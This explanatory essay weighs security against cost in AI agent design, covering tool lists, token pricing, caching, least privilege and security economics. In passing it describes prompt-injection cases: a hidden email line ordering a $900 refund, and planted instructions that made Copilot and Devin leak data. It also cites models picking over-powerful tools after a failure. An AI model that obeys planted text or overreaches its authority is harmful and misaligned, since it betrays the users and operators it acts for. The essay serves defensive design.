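# When security and efficiency coincide or conflict in AI agent design

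## How AI agents get tools, access and copies, and what each costs

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model reads a task, chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again until the task ends. It acts through tools, which are functions that a surrounding program runs when the model calls them, such as searching files, sending email or typing a command into a shell. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing similarly, as models that work on a person's behalf by repeatedly calling tools.

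An agent's developer decides which tools it gets, how much access those tools carry and how many copies of it run at once. Each decision affects both what the agent costs and how much harm it could do. Some people argue that a more restricted agent is also cheaper. Others argue that protection adds expense and slows the agent down, which is why developers leave it out. A third view is that a well-placed boundary makes up for its expense because people no longer have to watch every step. One ordinary support task involves nearly everything they disagree about.

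### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop to say that a kettle arrived broken and to ask for the $80 back. The shop's agent has three tools: one reads the support inbox, one looks up orders and one issues refunds. The refund tool could be the one in AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, a tutorial for Amazon's cloud service for running agents. A tool definition is the text the model is given so that it knows a tool exists and how to call it. The definition for this tool is a few lines long, with a name (process_refund), a one-sentence description and one required input, the amount in dollars.

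The model only produces text. To look up an order, for example, it writes a short structured request. The program around the model, called the host, has the tool run with any credential it needs. The host then adds the result to the model's context, which is the text the model works from, and sends the whole context back to the model for the next step.

| Step | New text the model sees | Call it makes | Credential behind the call | Input tokens on the bill |
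|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shop's instructions and three tool definitions | Read the next support email | The shop's mailbox login | 2,000 |
| 2 | The customer's email | Look up the order | An account on the order database | 2,500 |
| 3 | The order record | Refund $80 | The shop's key at its payment company | 3,000 |
| 4 | Confirmation of the refund | None: it writes the reply | None | 3,500 |

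Companies measure and bill model use in units of text called tokens. A token is about four characters, or three quarters of an English word, according to *Pricing*, the rate card of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The token counts in the table are made-up round numbers, but the prices are real. Anthropic charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The 11,000 input tokens therefore cost 2.2 cents, and if the model writes 100 tokens at each step, its output adds 0.4 cents.

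Most of those 2.6 cents go toward sending the same text repeatedly. The host sends the opening instructions and tool definitions four times, which accounts for 8,000 of the 11,000 input tokens. Anthropic offers a discount called prompt caching. Storing the opening text costs 25% extra once, and each later read costs a tenth of the normal price. With caching, processing the refund costs about 1.6 cents. Repetition adds more to the cost of longer tasks, since the host resends every result in the context at each later step, and Anthropic advises developers to limit how much the context grows.

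None of the credentials in the table belongs to the customer. The customer asked for the refund, the model chose to issue it, the shop held the key and the payment company carried out the refund. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that this split brings back an old security problem, the confused deputy, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Here the shop's agent can issue refunds, and the customer, who cannot, can write some of the text that the agent reads.

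An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, planting instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent strays from its user's task. An email to the shop might end with a line in white type telling the support assistant to refund $900. The model receives the shop's instructions and the email as one continuous text, with no sure way to tell which parts have the shop's authority. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a real email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. A hidden prompt in the message made Copilot search for private data and put it into a link, which sent the data to the attacker when the user clicked. Forbidding agents to take direction from anything they read would not work, because tool documentation directs them in the same way. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish an attack from a useful adjustment by where the text came from and how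 far it changes the task.

### The Model Context Protocol

The shop's mailbox, order database and payment account probably come from three different companies. The common standard for connecting such systems to a model is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026). Under MCP, each outside system sits behind a server that offers tools, and the host connects to each server through a separate client. The MCP architecture page makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and obtaining the user's consent (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

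The client first asks the server for its list of tools. The server returns the definitions, and the host passes them to the model. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the tool's name and inputs to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the list may depend on the credential sent with the request, so a server can show callers only the tools they have permission to use. The server must still control access, check inputs and limit the rate of calls. Tool definitions are text that someone else wrote, and they go straight into the model's context, so a dishonest server can also use them for prompt injection.

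The standard has spread quickly. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported over 950 servers in Claude's own directory. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. Adding a tool to an agent now takes a line or two of configuration, which also gives the agent whatever access comes with the tool.

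### Exposure and authority

Suppose the shop, worried about refunds, removes the refund tool from the list given to the model. The agent's exposure, meaning the tools visible to the model at a given step, drops from three tools to two. Its authority, meaning what its tools and credentials allow it to do, may not have changed, because the payment key is still on the server and the refund function still works for any program that can reach it.

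The AWS tutorial happens to demonstrate this. Its final test sends two refund requests from a command line, with no model involved. A rule at the gateway, the point through which all tool calls pass, permits refunds under $1,000, so the request for $500 goes through and the request for $2,000 fails. Neither result depends on what any model can see. (The tutorial leaves the gateway open to all callers for simplicity; AWS tells developers to require authentication in production.)

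How much the leftover authority matters depends on what else the agent has. An agent that can only read mail and look up orders may have no route to the payment key. An agent with a shell might find the key in a settings file and call the payment company directly. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a similar attack on Devin, a coding agent, in which planted instructions led it to use its shell and browser to send secrets from its environment to an attacker. A sandbox, an enforced boundary on the files, network addresses and processes an agent can reach, would block that route without changing the tool list. The researchers recommend a sandbox that stops the agent from contacting arbitrary servers, and a rule against reading files that hold secrets unless the task requires it.

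A short tool list can also hide broad authority. The server described in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, documentation from the payments company Stripe, has a single tool for writing data, which lets an agent create customers, change invoices, cancel subscriptions and issue refunds. What the agent can do with that tool depends on its permissions. A person can sign in and grant the agent part of their access, or a developer can create a key for the agent with only the permissions it needs. Stripe gave developers until November 30, 2026 to stop connecting agents with full-access keys, and it marks refunds as needing a person's confirmation.

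### Copies and subagents

An agent reads one email at a time. To clear a backlog, the shop can start ten copies, each a running instance with its own context and often its own credentials. At Anthropic's listed rates, a one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5 with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens costs 70.5 cents without caching, including 8 cents for running time. Ten such sessions run in parallel cost $7.05 and still take one hour, if the work can be split into independent parts.

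A subagent is a copy that another agent starts to do part of its task. The shop's main agent might give the order lookup to a subagent and handle the refund itself. The subagent could have read-only access to orders, or it could inherit everything the main agent has, including the payment key. Surapani and colleagues warn that subagents may have separate memories, hidden prompts and credentials, which could let their authority drift from what the user delegated.

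### Least privilege, and why agents strain it

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists design principles for protecting shared computers. One of them, least privilege, is still the usual rule for how much authority to hand over. Every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Another principle, economy of mechanism, is to keep the protection as simple and small as possible. Mistakes that open an unintended way in don't show up in normal use, so designers have to find them by inspecting the mechanism line by line, which is practical only if the mechanism is small.

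AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which only a user named John may process refunds, and only of $500 or less. The rule takes a few lines of Cedar, a language for writing such policies, but those lines permit only amounts below $500, so a refund of exactly $500 would fail. The mistake is harmless and a reader can spot it in seconds, but a similar one would be much harder to find in a policy of several thousand lines.

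The shop can write a rule like this because it knows in advance what its agent is for. Many agents have no such fixed purpose. Christodorescu and colleagues compare them with a phone app, whose developer builds it for known tasks and declares the permissions it needs. An analyst can then check the app's code against that declaration. A general-purpose agent works from a sentence its user types, with no developer who had a particular task in mind and no fixed program to inspect. In their example, a user of GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, asks an agent to comment on issue 745 that the job is done. Under least privilege, the agent could open that issue, write in its comment box, and do nothing else in the user's account, but nobody could have written that policy before the user typed the request.

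If the user then asks the same agent to summarize the issue, the agent needs a different set of privileges. Clearing its context before working out a new policy is safe, but the agent loses what it had learned. If it keeps the context, it has to work out the policy with text from strangers still in there. A second model could set the policy instead, but Christodorescu and colleagues note that attackers can target the 1% of cases that a 99% accurate check gets wrong.

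Users are often no better able to set the limits. Someone who wants an issue summarized may not know what a session token is or which web addresses are safe. The researchers object to asking users to confirm every page visit because users may lack both the expertise and the patience. Designers therefore have a strong incentive to be permissive, either by giving an agent more authority than its task needs or by removing checks on how it uses that authority.

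### Four kinds of cost

Restricting an agent costs something, and so does leaving it unrestricted. The costs fall under four heads, and different people tend to pay them.

Building a control takes staff time before the agent handles any mail. To set the $1,000 refund limit in the AWS tutorial, the developer deploys the gateway, copies its address into a short rule, adds the rule and deploys again. Each deployment takes two to three minutes. Real systems have many users and tools, and the MCP maintainers say that implementers spend most of their integration time on authorization. The developer of the agent or of the tool server usually pays for this work and passes on what it can in the price.

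Running the control adds a cost to each task. The gateway has to check and log every call, a second model may have to screen incoming mail, and an employee may have to approve large refunds. The operator (the company that deploys the agent) normally pays for all of this, though not always on the same bill. Anthropic stops charging for the running time of a hosted session while it waits for someone to confirm a tool call, so the operator pays for that wait through its payroll. Some restrictions lower the running cost, for instance by reducing the number of tool definitions sent to the model.

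Delayed or lost work is harder to see because no invoice records it. A customer whose valid $2,000 claim exceeds the refund limit has to wait for an employee to take over. That takes up the customer's time and the employee's, and the shop may lose business.

Expected loss from incidents is the chance of an incident multiplied by its size. If the shop's agent handles 100,000 emails a year and one in 10,000 leads to a wrongful refund averaging $400, the shop should expect to lose $4,000 a year. The worst case can be far larger, and it depends on the agent's blast radius, the most damage it could do with the authority it holds. The $1,000 limit applies to each call separately, so fifty refunds of $999 would all pass, totaling $49,950. Surapani and colleagues count the lack of limits on such running totals among the main unsolved gaps in agent authorization.

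For a year of *n* tasks, the four costs add up to

*B* + *n*(*r* + *w* + *pL*)

where *B* is the cost of building the control, *r* the cost of running it per task, *w* the work delayed or lost per task, *p* the chance that a task ends in an incident and *L* the average loss when one does. A restriction makes sense for everyone taken together if it lowers this sum. But no single party pays the whole of it. Wrongful refunds come out of the shop's own account. If the agent leaks the order database instead, much of the loss falls on customers whose names and addresses are in it. Economists call a cost of that sort an externality, because it lands on someone other than the person who made the decision.

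## The view that restricting an agent also makes it cheaper

Most controls raise the running cost *r* in that sum and pay off only if they lower the expected loss *pL* by more. Cutting an agent's tools looks like an exception, because it may lower both. Okta's *Fewer tools, fewer tokens* (2026) gives the plainest version of the case. Okta calls the price of listing tools an agent never uses the "tool tax", and argues that removing them shrinks the token bill and the blast radius together. The argument runs like this:

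1. Every tool the model can see costs tokens on every call.
2. Tools the task doesn't need lead the model into wrong choices, which waste more tokens and sometimes sink the task.
3. Authority the task doesn't need does no good and adds to the damage if something goes wrong.
4. So removing unneeded tools saves money and reduces risk at the same time.

Okta sells software that controls which people and programs can access a company's systems, and its post recommends one of those products. AWS's guidance page for cloud customers, *AGENTCOST02-BP02 Cost optimize token consumption through efficient prompt engineering*, lists sending every tool description on every call as a common mistake and recommends AWS's own gateway as the remedy. GitHub, which hosts code and sells the programming assistant Copilot, came to similar advice without making a security argument. Its engineers wanted a faster and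 more accurate assistant.

### What tool definitions cost

The claim about tokens is the easiest to check. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* breaks down the tool definitions for an agent connected to five common workplace services through MCP. The last column divides one figure by the other.

| Server | What it is for | Tools | Tokens of definitions | Tokens per tool |
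|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Hosting code | 35 | 26,000 | 740 |
| Slack | Workplace chat | 11 | 21,000 | 1,900 |
| Sentry | Tracking software errors | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Grafana | Monitoring dashboards | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Splunk | Searching logs | 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | | 58 | 55,000 | 950 |

That is around 41,000 words of tool definitions before the agent starts work. Connecting Jira, a tracker for tasks and bugs, would add another 17,000 tokens, and Anthropic has seen definitions reach 134,000 tokens in its own systems.

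In Okta's internal modeling, limiting an agent's tool list to the tools its user has permission to use removed more than 90% of them in some scenarios. Okta assumed the mix of users and their shares of the traffic, and used no customer data. The reduction must depend heavily on the user, since an agent acting for a helpdesk worker with read-only access needs only a few tools, while one acting for a top-level administrator would keep nearly all of them.

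Okta also assumes that token use rises almost in proportion to the number of tools. In the table, however, eleven Slack tools take up nearly as much text as 35 GitHub tools, so the relationship seems looser. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) puts a typical definition at only 200 tokens. The length of a tool's definition also doesn't track how dangerous the tool is. On Anthropic's rate card, the definition of a shell tool, which can run any command its sandbox allows, adds 325 tokens to a request. The set of web browser tools adds about 6,600, so a developer who only wanted to save tokens would drop the browser and keep the shell.

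Showing an agent fewer tools can reduce the tokens it uses over a whole task, according to a small test in *Smart Tool Selection* (Tzolov, 2025). The agent had to suggest what to wear in Amsterdam and find clothing shops that were open, which required three of its 28 tools. When the model saw only a search function at first and had to look up the other tools, total token use fell by 34% to 64% across models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, although the agent usually needed an extra request or two. Tzolov calls the measurements preliminary because they come from a few runs.

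### Whether surplus tools cause mistakes

A longer list of tools also gives the model more chances to make mistakes. The failures Anthropic sees most often are choosing the wrong tool and filling in the wrong inputs, especially when tools have similar names, such as notification-send-user and notification-send-channel. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Tool search tool*, Claude gets significantly worse at choosing the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50 available.

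*ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) describes several kinds of tool that can mislead a model. Some are irrelevant to the task. Others will only be useful later. For example, if the shop's agent can see the refund tool while it is still reading the complaint, it might issue the refund before looking up the order. Other tools are ready to run but don't advance the goal, and some carry a high risk that the task doesn't require.

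GitHub tested this idea in Copilot Chat, its assistant inside the VS Code editor. The assistant came with about 40 built-in tools, and outside servers could take the total into the hundreds. GitHub cut the default list to 13, covering the layout of a project, reading and editing files, searching, and using the terminal. On benchmarks including SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs) and SWE-bench Verified (real bugs from open-source projects), the shorter list raised the success rate by 2 to 5 percentage points with both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the full list, the agent ignored explicit instructions, misused tools and called unnecessary ones. Real users received the first token 190 milliseconds sooner on average with the shorter list, and the complete response 400 milliseconds sooner.

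The gain is modest, though GitHub got it by removing tools. It picked the 13 tools using data on usage and performance, so the list suits the programming work that GitHub measured. A company with a different product would have to choose its own list. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may handle long lists of tools better.

The evidence on newer models is mixed. *ComplexMCP* (2026) reports that the problem has largely disappeared for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 still do markedly worse with more than 300 tools. Anthropic's internal tests suggest that Opus 4 is less robust, since hiding most tools until the model searched for them raised its accuracy from 49% to 74%. The two sources used different tasks, so they don't settle how much a long list hurts any one model. But in Anthropic's tests the gain from hiding tools was smaller for Opus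 4.5, whose accuracy rose from 79.5% to 88.1%, and it may be smaller still for the models companies use today.

Short lists can fail too, either because the right tool is missing or because the model doesn't pick it. A success rate combines these two failures, but Repantis and colleagues, who work at Meta, separate them. They trained a small program to decide how many tools to show for each request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly 93.1% of the time from these shorter lists, against 87.1% when it always saw five tools. The gap was wider when the right tool was on the list but not ranked first, at 76.8% against 60.9%.

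In a test with a collection of 370 tools, lists averaging 1.4 tools contained the right one only 85.0% of the time, compared with 97.5% for a fixed list of five. A model can recover from a distracting tool, but it can't call one that isn't on its list. In the cost formula, an overly short list reduces *r* but increases *w*, the work delayed or lost.

### Whether unused authority is only a liability

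The security half of the argument is least privilege applied to tools: one that no task needs only adds to the blast radius. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the visible tool list as the agent's standing authority, and argues that a high-risk tool should appear only when the task requires it and someone has authorized its use. (One defense against prompt injection works similarly, by choosing the tools before the agent reads anything an outsider wrote.)

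Even without an attacker, giving an agent authority it doesn't need can make incidents more likely as well as larger. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites a benchmark called ToolPrivBench, in which models often chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would have been enough, and did so more often after a temporary failure. For example, if the shop's order lookup times out and the agent also has a tool for administering the whole database, it may well try that next.

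The weak point is the word "unneeded", because a rarely used tool can still be needed. The shop's agent might have to cancel a subscription only once a month, but without the cancellation tool, that customer must wait for an employee. Removing the tool may still be the right decision despite the delay.

A shorter tool list doesn't always mean less authority, as with the shop's hidden refund tool. It does with Okta, which checks permissions again before each call runs, so the agent can't use a tool that is missing from its list. But GitHub put its other 27 tools into four groups that the model can open at any time, and AWS's gateway feature picks tools by their relevance to the request. The GitHub and AWS designs lower the token bill but leave the agent with about as much authority as before.

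### The bill with and without caching

Suppose an agent connected to the five servers makes 30 model calls to finish a task. It sends 55,000 tokens of definitions with each call, or 1.65 million input tokens in total. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable public model for technical work, costs $8 per million input tokens, so the definitions alone cost $13.20.

Prompt caching cuts the total by 93%, to 87 cents. The first call stores the definitions at $10 per million tokens, which costs 55 cents. The other 29 calls read them back at 20 cents per million, which costs 32 cents. Cached text usually costs a tenth of the normal price, but it costs less than that on the newest Claude models, and only a fortieth on Fable 5.2. The table shows the cost of the same 1.65 million tokens on several models, using Anthropic's rates and those in OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

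| Model | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $13.20 | $0.87 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $13.20 | $1.19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $6.60 | $0.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $3.30 | $0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (older) | $24.75 | $3.42 |

Measured costs show similar savings. In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) ran research agents with and without caching. With a 50,000-token opening prompt, caching cut the median cost of a session on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 66.7 cents to 8.0 cents. Across the four models in their main test, which used 10,000-token prompts, it cut costs by 41% to 80%.

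Caching doesn't change the percentage savings that Okta reports, since removing 90% of the definitions still removes 90% of their cost. But with caching, the definitions cost only 87 cents a task on Fable 5.2, so the company saves 78 cents a task rather than $11.88. Over 10,000 tasks a year, it saves about $7,800, which is worth having but far less than the $118,800 it would save without caching.

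These figures assume that the cache lasts for the whole task. Anthropic's default cache expires after five minutes without use. If the agent waits 20 minutes for someone to approve an action, the next call has to store the definitions again, which costs another 55 cents. OpenAI's default cache lasts at least 30 minutes.

Caching doesn't reduce the space that tool definitions take up, and the agent still sees every distracting tool. That space can also raise the price. Anthropic charges five times as much per token for Claude Haiku 5.5, its cheapest current model, when a request is longer than 100,000 tokens, and cached text counts toward that length. An agent with 55,000 tokens of definitions reaches the higher price once its instructions and work exceed 45,000 tokens. With a tenth of the definitions, it could fit more than twice as much instruction and work under the limit.

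### When a shorter list costs more

A cache works only if each request starts with exactly the same text as an earlier one. Tool definitions come first in a request to Claude, followed by the developer's instructions and then the conversation. Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching* therefore warns that modifying the definitions invalidates the entire cache. OpenAI similarly advises developers to keep the definitions and their order stable.

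This is a problem for the strictest form of least privilege, in which the agent gets only the tools it needs at that moment. *ToolChoiceConfusion* proposes one such method. It records what each tool requires and produces, finds the shortest chain of calls from the present state to the goal, and gives the model only the tools that can run next. The shop's agent would get the mail reader, then the order lookup, then the refund tool. Each change to the tool list invalidates the cache.

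The table gives the total input cost, including the conversation, of the same 30 calls on Fable 5.2 under four designs, if the rest of the context grows by 2,000 tokens per call.

| Tool list | Input tokens sent | Input cost |
|---|---|---|
| All 58 tools, no caching | 2.58 million | $20.64 |
| A new 3,000-token list at every step, no cache hits | 1.02 million | $8.16 |
| All 58 tools, cached | 2.58 million | $1.64 |
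| A fixed 5,500-token list, cached | 1.10 million | $0.86 |

The tool list that changes at every step sends 60% fewer tokens than the full list but costs about five times as much as the full list does with caching. Counting only tokens would therefore rank the two in the wrong order. The cheapest design is a short list that stays the same throughout the task. An occasional change is affordable, since storing a 30,000-token conversation in the cache again costs about 30 cents. For example, an agent could do all its reading with one set of tools and then switch to another to make changes.

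Developers can also restrict an agent without changing the tool definitions. OpenAI's allowed_tools setting limits which tools the model may call while keeping the full list in place. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, enforces a rule blocking a particular shell command when the model tries to run it, so the cache stays valid. Banning a whole tool partway through a session can invalidate the cache if Claude Code loaded all the definitions at the start.

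Okta objects that refusing a call comes too late, because the company has already paid for the tokens that described the tool. That's true, but caching makes those tokens cheap. A company that wants permissions to vary during a task may do best to pay for the full list of tool definitions and refuse the calls it doesn't want, which gives it the security benefit without saving money on definitions.

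Lumer and colleagues suggest another way to protect the cache, which is to keep a fixed set of general-purpose functions and let the agent write code for whatever varies. This may be good advice on cost, but it is hard to reconcile with least privilege, since a tool that runs arbitrary code can do far more than the narrow tools it replaces.

Very short lists run into a smaller trap. OpenAI's current models cache nothing shorter than 1,024 tokens. Suppose 30 brief, separate requests to GPT-6.2 Astra share only their opening instructions and tool definitions. If that opening is 1,100 tokens long, caching brings its total cost to 2.4 cents. Trimming it to 500 tokens makes it too short to cache, and the cost rises to 12 cents. More generally, if storing text costs *a* times the normal price, reading it costs *b* times, and *k* requests share it, then padding a short opening to 1,024 tokens saves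 money whenever its original length is above

1,024 × (*b* + (*a* − *b*)/*k*)

For GPT-6.2 Astra, *a* is 1.25 and *b* is 0.05, so the threshold for 30 requests is about 92 tokens. The sums are tiny, but an agent that sorts thousands of emails could run into this often.

### Who works out the smaller list

Someone has to decide which tools an agent doesn't need, and keep that decision up to date. In Okta's product, an administrator sets which tools each identity may use. Okta makes a good point that this takes little extra work, because companies already keep records of who may access what and can use them to shorten the tool list. But those records cover everything a person may do, which is usually much more than one task needs, so limiting the agent to the tools for one task takes more work. Agent providers usually advise switching on tools only as needed, which Christodorescu and colleagues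 describe as enforcing least privilege by hand.

GitHub's team first asked a language model to sort the tools into groups. This was slow and used a great many tokens, and the model sometimes left tools out. The team then grouped tools with similar descriptions using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The assistant still opened the wrong groups. When asked to fix a bug and merge the result, it often went through search, documentation and local version-control tools before finding the merge tool. Each group it opened caused a cache miss and an extra round trip.

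So GitHub built another system, which compares the user's request with all the tools and opens the likely ones in advance. In benchmarks, the model already had the right tool available 94.5% of the times it needed one, compared with 69.0% for the default fixed list. GitHub can spread that work over a very large number of users, which a shop with one support agent can't do, although the shop also has far fewer tools to sort through.

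Automation may take over some of the work. *SkillScope* (2026) looks for excessive privileges in skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular kind of job, and rewrites the skills to remove those privileges. Processing 200 skills took 5,451 model calls, 8.3 million input tokens and 1.0 million output tokens. At Claude Sonnet 5.5's prices, that comes to about $27, or 14 cents a skill, which is far less than an engineer's time would cost. Someone would have to repeat the analysis whenever a skill changed, and it suits packages with a definite purpose better than an agent that accepts any request.

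For work that people still do by hand, the saving depends on how often the agent runs. Suppose an administrator who costs $60 an hour spends ten hours setting up a list with 90% fewer tokens of definitions, then two hours a month maintaining it. The first year costs $2,040. In the Fable 5.2 example, the token savings cover that after 172 tasks without caching. With caching, it takes about 2,600 tasks, or seven a day, and about 7,600 on Sonnet 5.5. If the agent runs less often than that, the savings don't cover the labor, and the remaining reasons to shorten the list are fewer mistakes and a smaller blast radius.

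## The view that protection costs money, so developers leave it out

A short tool list can lower the token bill, but most other controls save money only by reducing the expected loss *pL*. If that loss falls on someone else, the developer pays for the control without benefiting from it. Researchers have made this argument about ordinary computers since around 2000, and it applies to agents with little change.

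### Who pays and who suffers

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) begins with disputed cash machine withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so banks there grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively.

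Anderson concludes that trouble is likely wherever the people who could protect a system are not the ones who suffer when it fails. In one of his examples, from the economist Hal Varian, a computer owner might happily pay $100 for antivirus software to protect their own machine, but would hardly pay $1 to stop that machine from being used to attack Amazon. *Information Security Economics* likens an insecure computer to a coal fire, whose owner doesn't pay for the smoke. Likewise, the online shop has more reason to pay for a control that stops wrongful refunds than for one that stops a hijacked agent from emailing malicious links to strangers.

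Competition adds to the problem. Software markets often end up with one dominant firm, because a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it and switching is expensive. Anderson argues that it can therefore be rational to release a product early and fix its security a few versions later. A new platform also has to attract application developers, and strict security makes their work harder. Microsoft's Windows NT had access controls, but they often made no difference because most applications ran with administrator privileges or close to it.

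A developer faces the same choice each time they give an agent a credential. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding agent connected to GitHub with an older type of access token. The agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. Summarizing the open issues in one repository takes only two read-only tools. A token limited to that job would have stopped a reported attack, in which instructions in a public repository led an agent to publish its user's private code. But the user's next task, such as fixing a failing build, might need a different token. Each switch between narrow tokens interrupts the work, while the broad token causes no trouble until something goes wrong.

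### The cost of people's attention

Users skip protection too, and Herley (2009) argues in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that they are often right to. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year, and each victim spends 10 hours cleaning up. The average user loses six minutes a year, or about one second a day. A precaution that takes more than a second a day therefore uses more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

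Herley applies the same test to advice on spotting fake banking sites. He put American losses from phishing at no more than $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million people online. At the minimum wage of the time, that equaled less than three minutes of each person's time a year. Banks also refunded most victims, so users saved almost nothing by avoiding phishing. Security measures can also cost companies money. If a tenth of Wells Fargo's 48 million customers needed help resetting a password, at $10 each, the bank would spend $48 million, nearly as much as Herley's upper estimate of phishing losses for the whole country.

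Suppose an agent's requests for approval take 100 seconds of its user's working day, or about seven hours over 250 days. If the approvals would prevent an incident that has a 1% chance of happening each year, the incident would have to take nearly 700 hours of the user's work to match the time spent on approvals. An agent that can only read a calendar probably can't do that much damage, but some agents can, for instance by deleting a company's records, and there may be no one to refund the loss the way the banks did.

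Employees also have limited patience for security. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) propose that organizations manage people's willingness to comply like money, because it limits how well any security measure can work. Herley cites their finding that workers routinely ignored orders to encrypt sensitive data on laptops and portable drives. Interviews with 126 employees about why they broke security rules, reported in *Comply or die is dead*, also pointed to a conflict between security and getting work done. Reviewing a harmless file search uses some of the same patience as reviewing a $900 refund, so a developer who requires approval for file searches may make the refund check less effective.

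### How much a firm should spend

Some protection isn't worth buying even for a firm that would bear the whole loss. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, give a simple model of where to stop. A firm faces a probability *v* of a breach that would cost it *L*. If it spends *z* on security, the probability falls to *S*(*z*, *v*). The firm chooses *z* to make this as large as possible:

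(*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*))*L* − *z*

The first part is the expected loss that the spending prevents, and the second is the spending itself. Gordon and Loeb include the chance that anyone attacks at all in *L*, but the example below treats an attack as certain. They assume that each extra dollar lowers the probability that an attack succeeds, but by less than the dollar before. The firm should therefore stop spending when one more dollar would prevent only one more dollar of expected loss.

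Suppose a company's agent has access to a customer database. There is a 10% chance of a breach this year, and a breach would cost $5 million. Take the simplest of Gordon and Loeb's breach functions, *S* = *v*/(*az* + 1), where *a* measures how much security a dollar buys. If *a* is 0.00001 per dollar, the first $100,000 halves the chance of a breach. Setting the benefit of the last dollar equal to one gives the best spend:

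*z*\* = (√(*avL*) − 1)/*a*

Here *avL* is 5, and its square root is about 2.236, so the company should spend about $124,000 on security. That cuts the chance of a breach to about 4.5% and the expected loss from $500,000 to $224,000. Spending and expected loss together come to $347,000, which is $153,000 less than the expected loss with no spending. Another $100,000 of security would prevent only $69,000 of expected loss, so the company should accept the remaining risk.

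### The 37% limit and its exceptions

In this example, the best spend is just under 25% of the expected loss *vL*. With this breach function it can never exceed 25%, because the ratio of the best spend to the expected loss is (√*x* − 1)/*x*, where *x* = *avL*, and that ratio peaks at one quarter when *x* is 4. Gordon and Loeb proved that the best spend never exceeds *vL*/*e*, or about 37% of the expected loss, for two wider families of functions, *v*/(*az* + 1)^*β* with *β* of at least 1, and *v*^(*az* + 1).

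In the second family, protecting a system that is very easy to breach can cost more than it saves. With *a* at 0.00001 and *L* at $400,000, the firm should spend nothing if *v* is below about 10% or above about 70%. An agent that follows almost any instruction planted in its mail might fall in the upper range, where a modest filter would achieve little. In the model, the firm can lower only the chance of a breach, but a company in that position could instead reduce the loss by taking away some of the agent's authority.

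Later work showed how far the 37% limit extends. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov generalized it to a large array of breach functions. It holds as long as each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found exceptions by considering threats that a firm can eliminate completely for some price *b*. He used this function for spending below *b*:

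*S* = *v*(1 − *z*/*b*)^*k*

As *k* falls toward 2, the best amount to spend can approach 50% of the expected loss. It can approach 100% if *k* can fall toward 1, which requires relaxing a condition on the smoothness of the curve.

Some agent controls look more like Willemson's case. Deleting the payment key ends the risk of a wrongful refund through that key, whereas a better filter only reduces it. Gordon and Loeb also assume that new security has no fixed costs, but much of a gateway's cost is in building it. Willemson adds that there is no reason to think either of Gordon and Loeb's families of functions describes a real system. The 37% figure therefore isn't a reliable ceiling on a company's budget for agent security. The model is more useful for showing how the best level of spending changes when the firm bears less of the loss.

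### When others bear the loss

If the company bore only a fifth of the $5 million loss and its customers bore the rest, the company's *L* would be $1 million and *avL* would be 1. Its best spend would then be zero, because the first dollar of security would save it exactly a dollar and every later dollar would save less. The table shows what the company would choose at different shares of the loss.

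| Share of the loss the company bears | Company's best spend | Chance of a breach | Spending plus expected loss for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $124,000 | 4.5% | $347,000 |
| 80% | $100,000 | 5.0% | $350,000 |
| 50% | $58,000 | 6.3% | $374,000 |
| 20% or less | $0 | 10.0% | $500,000 |

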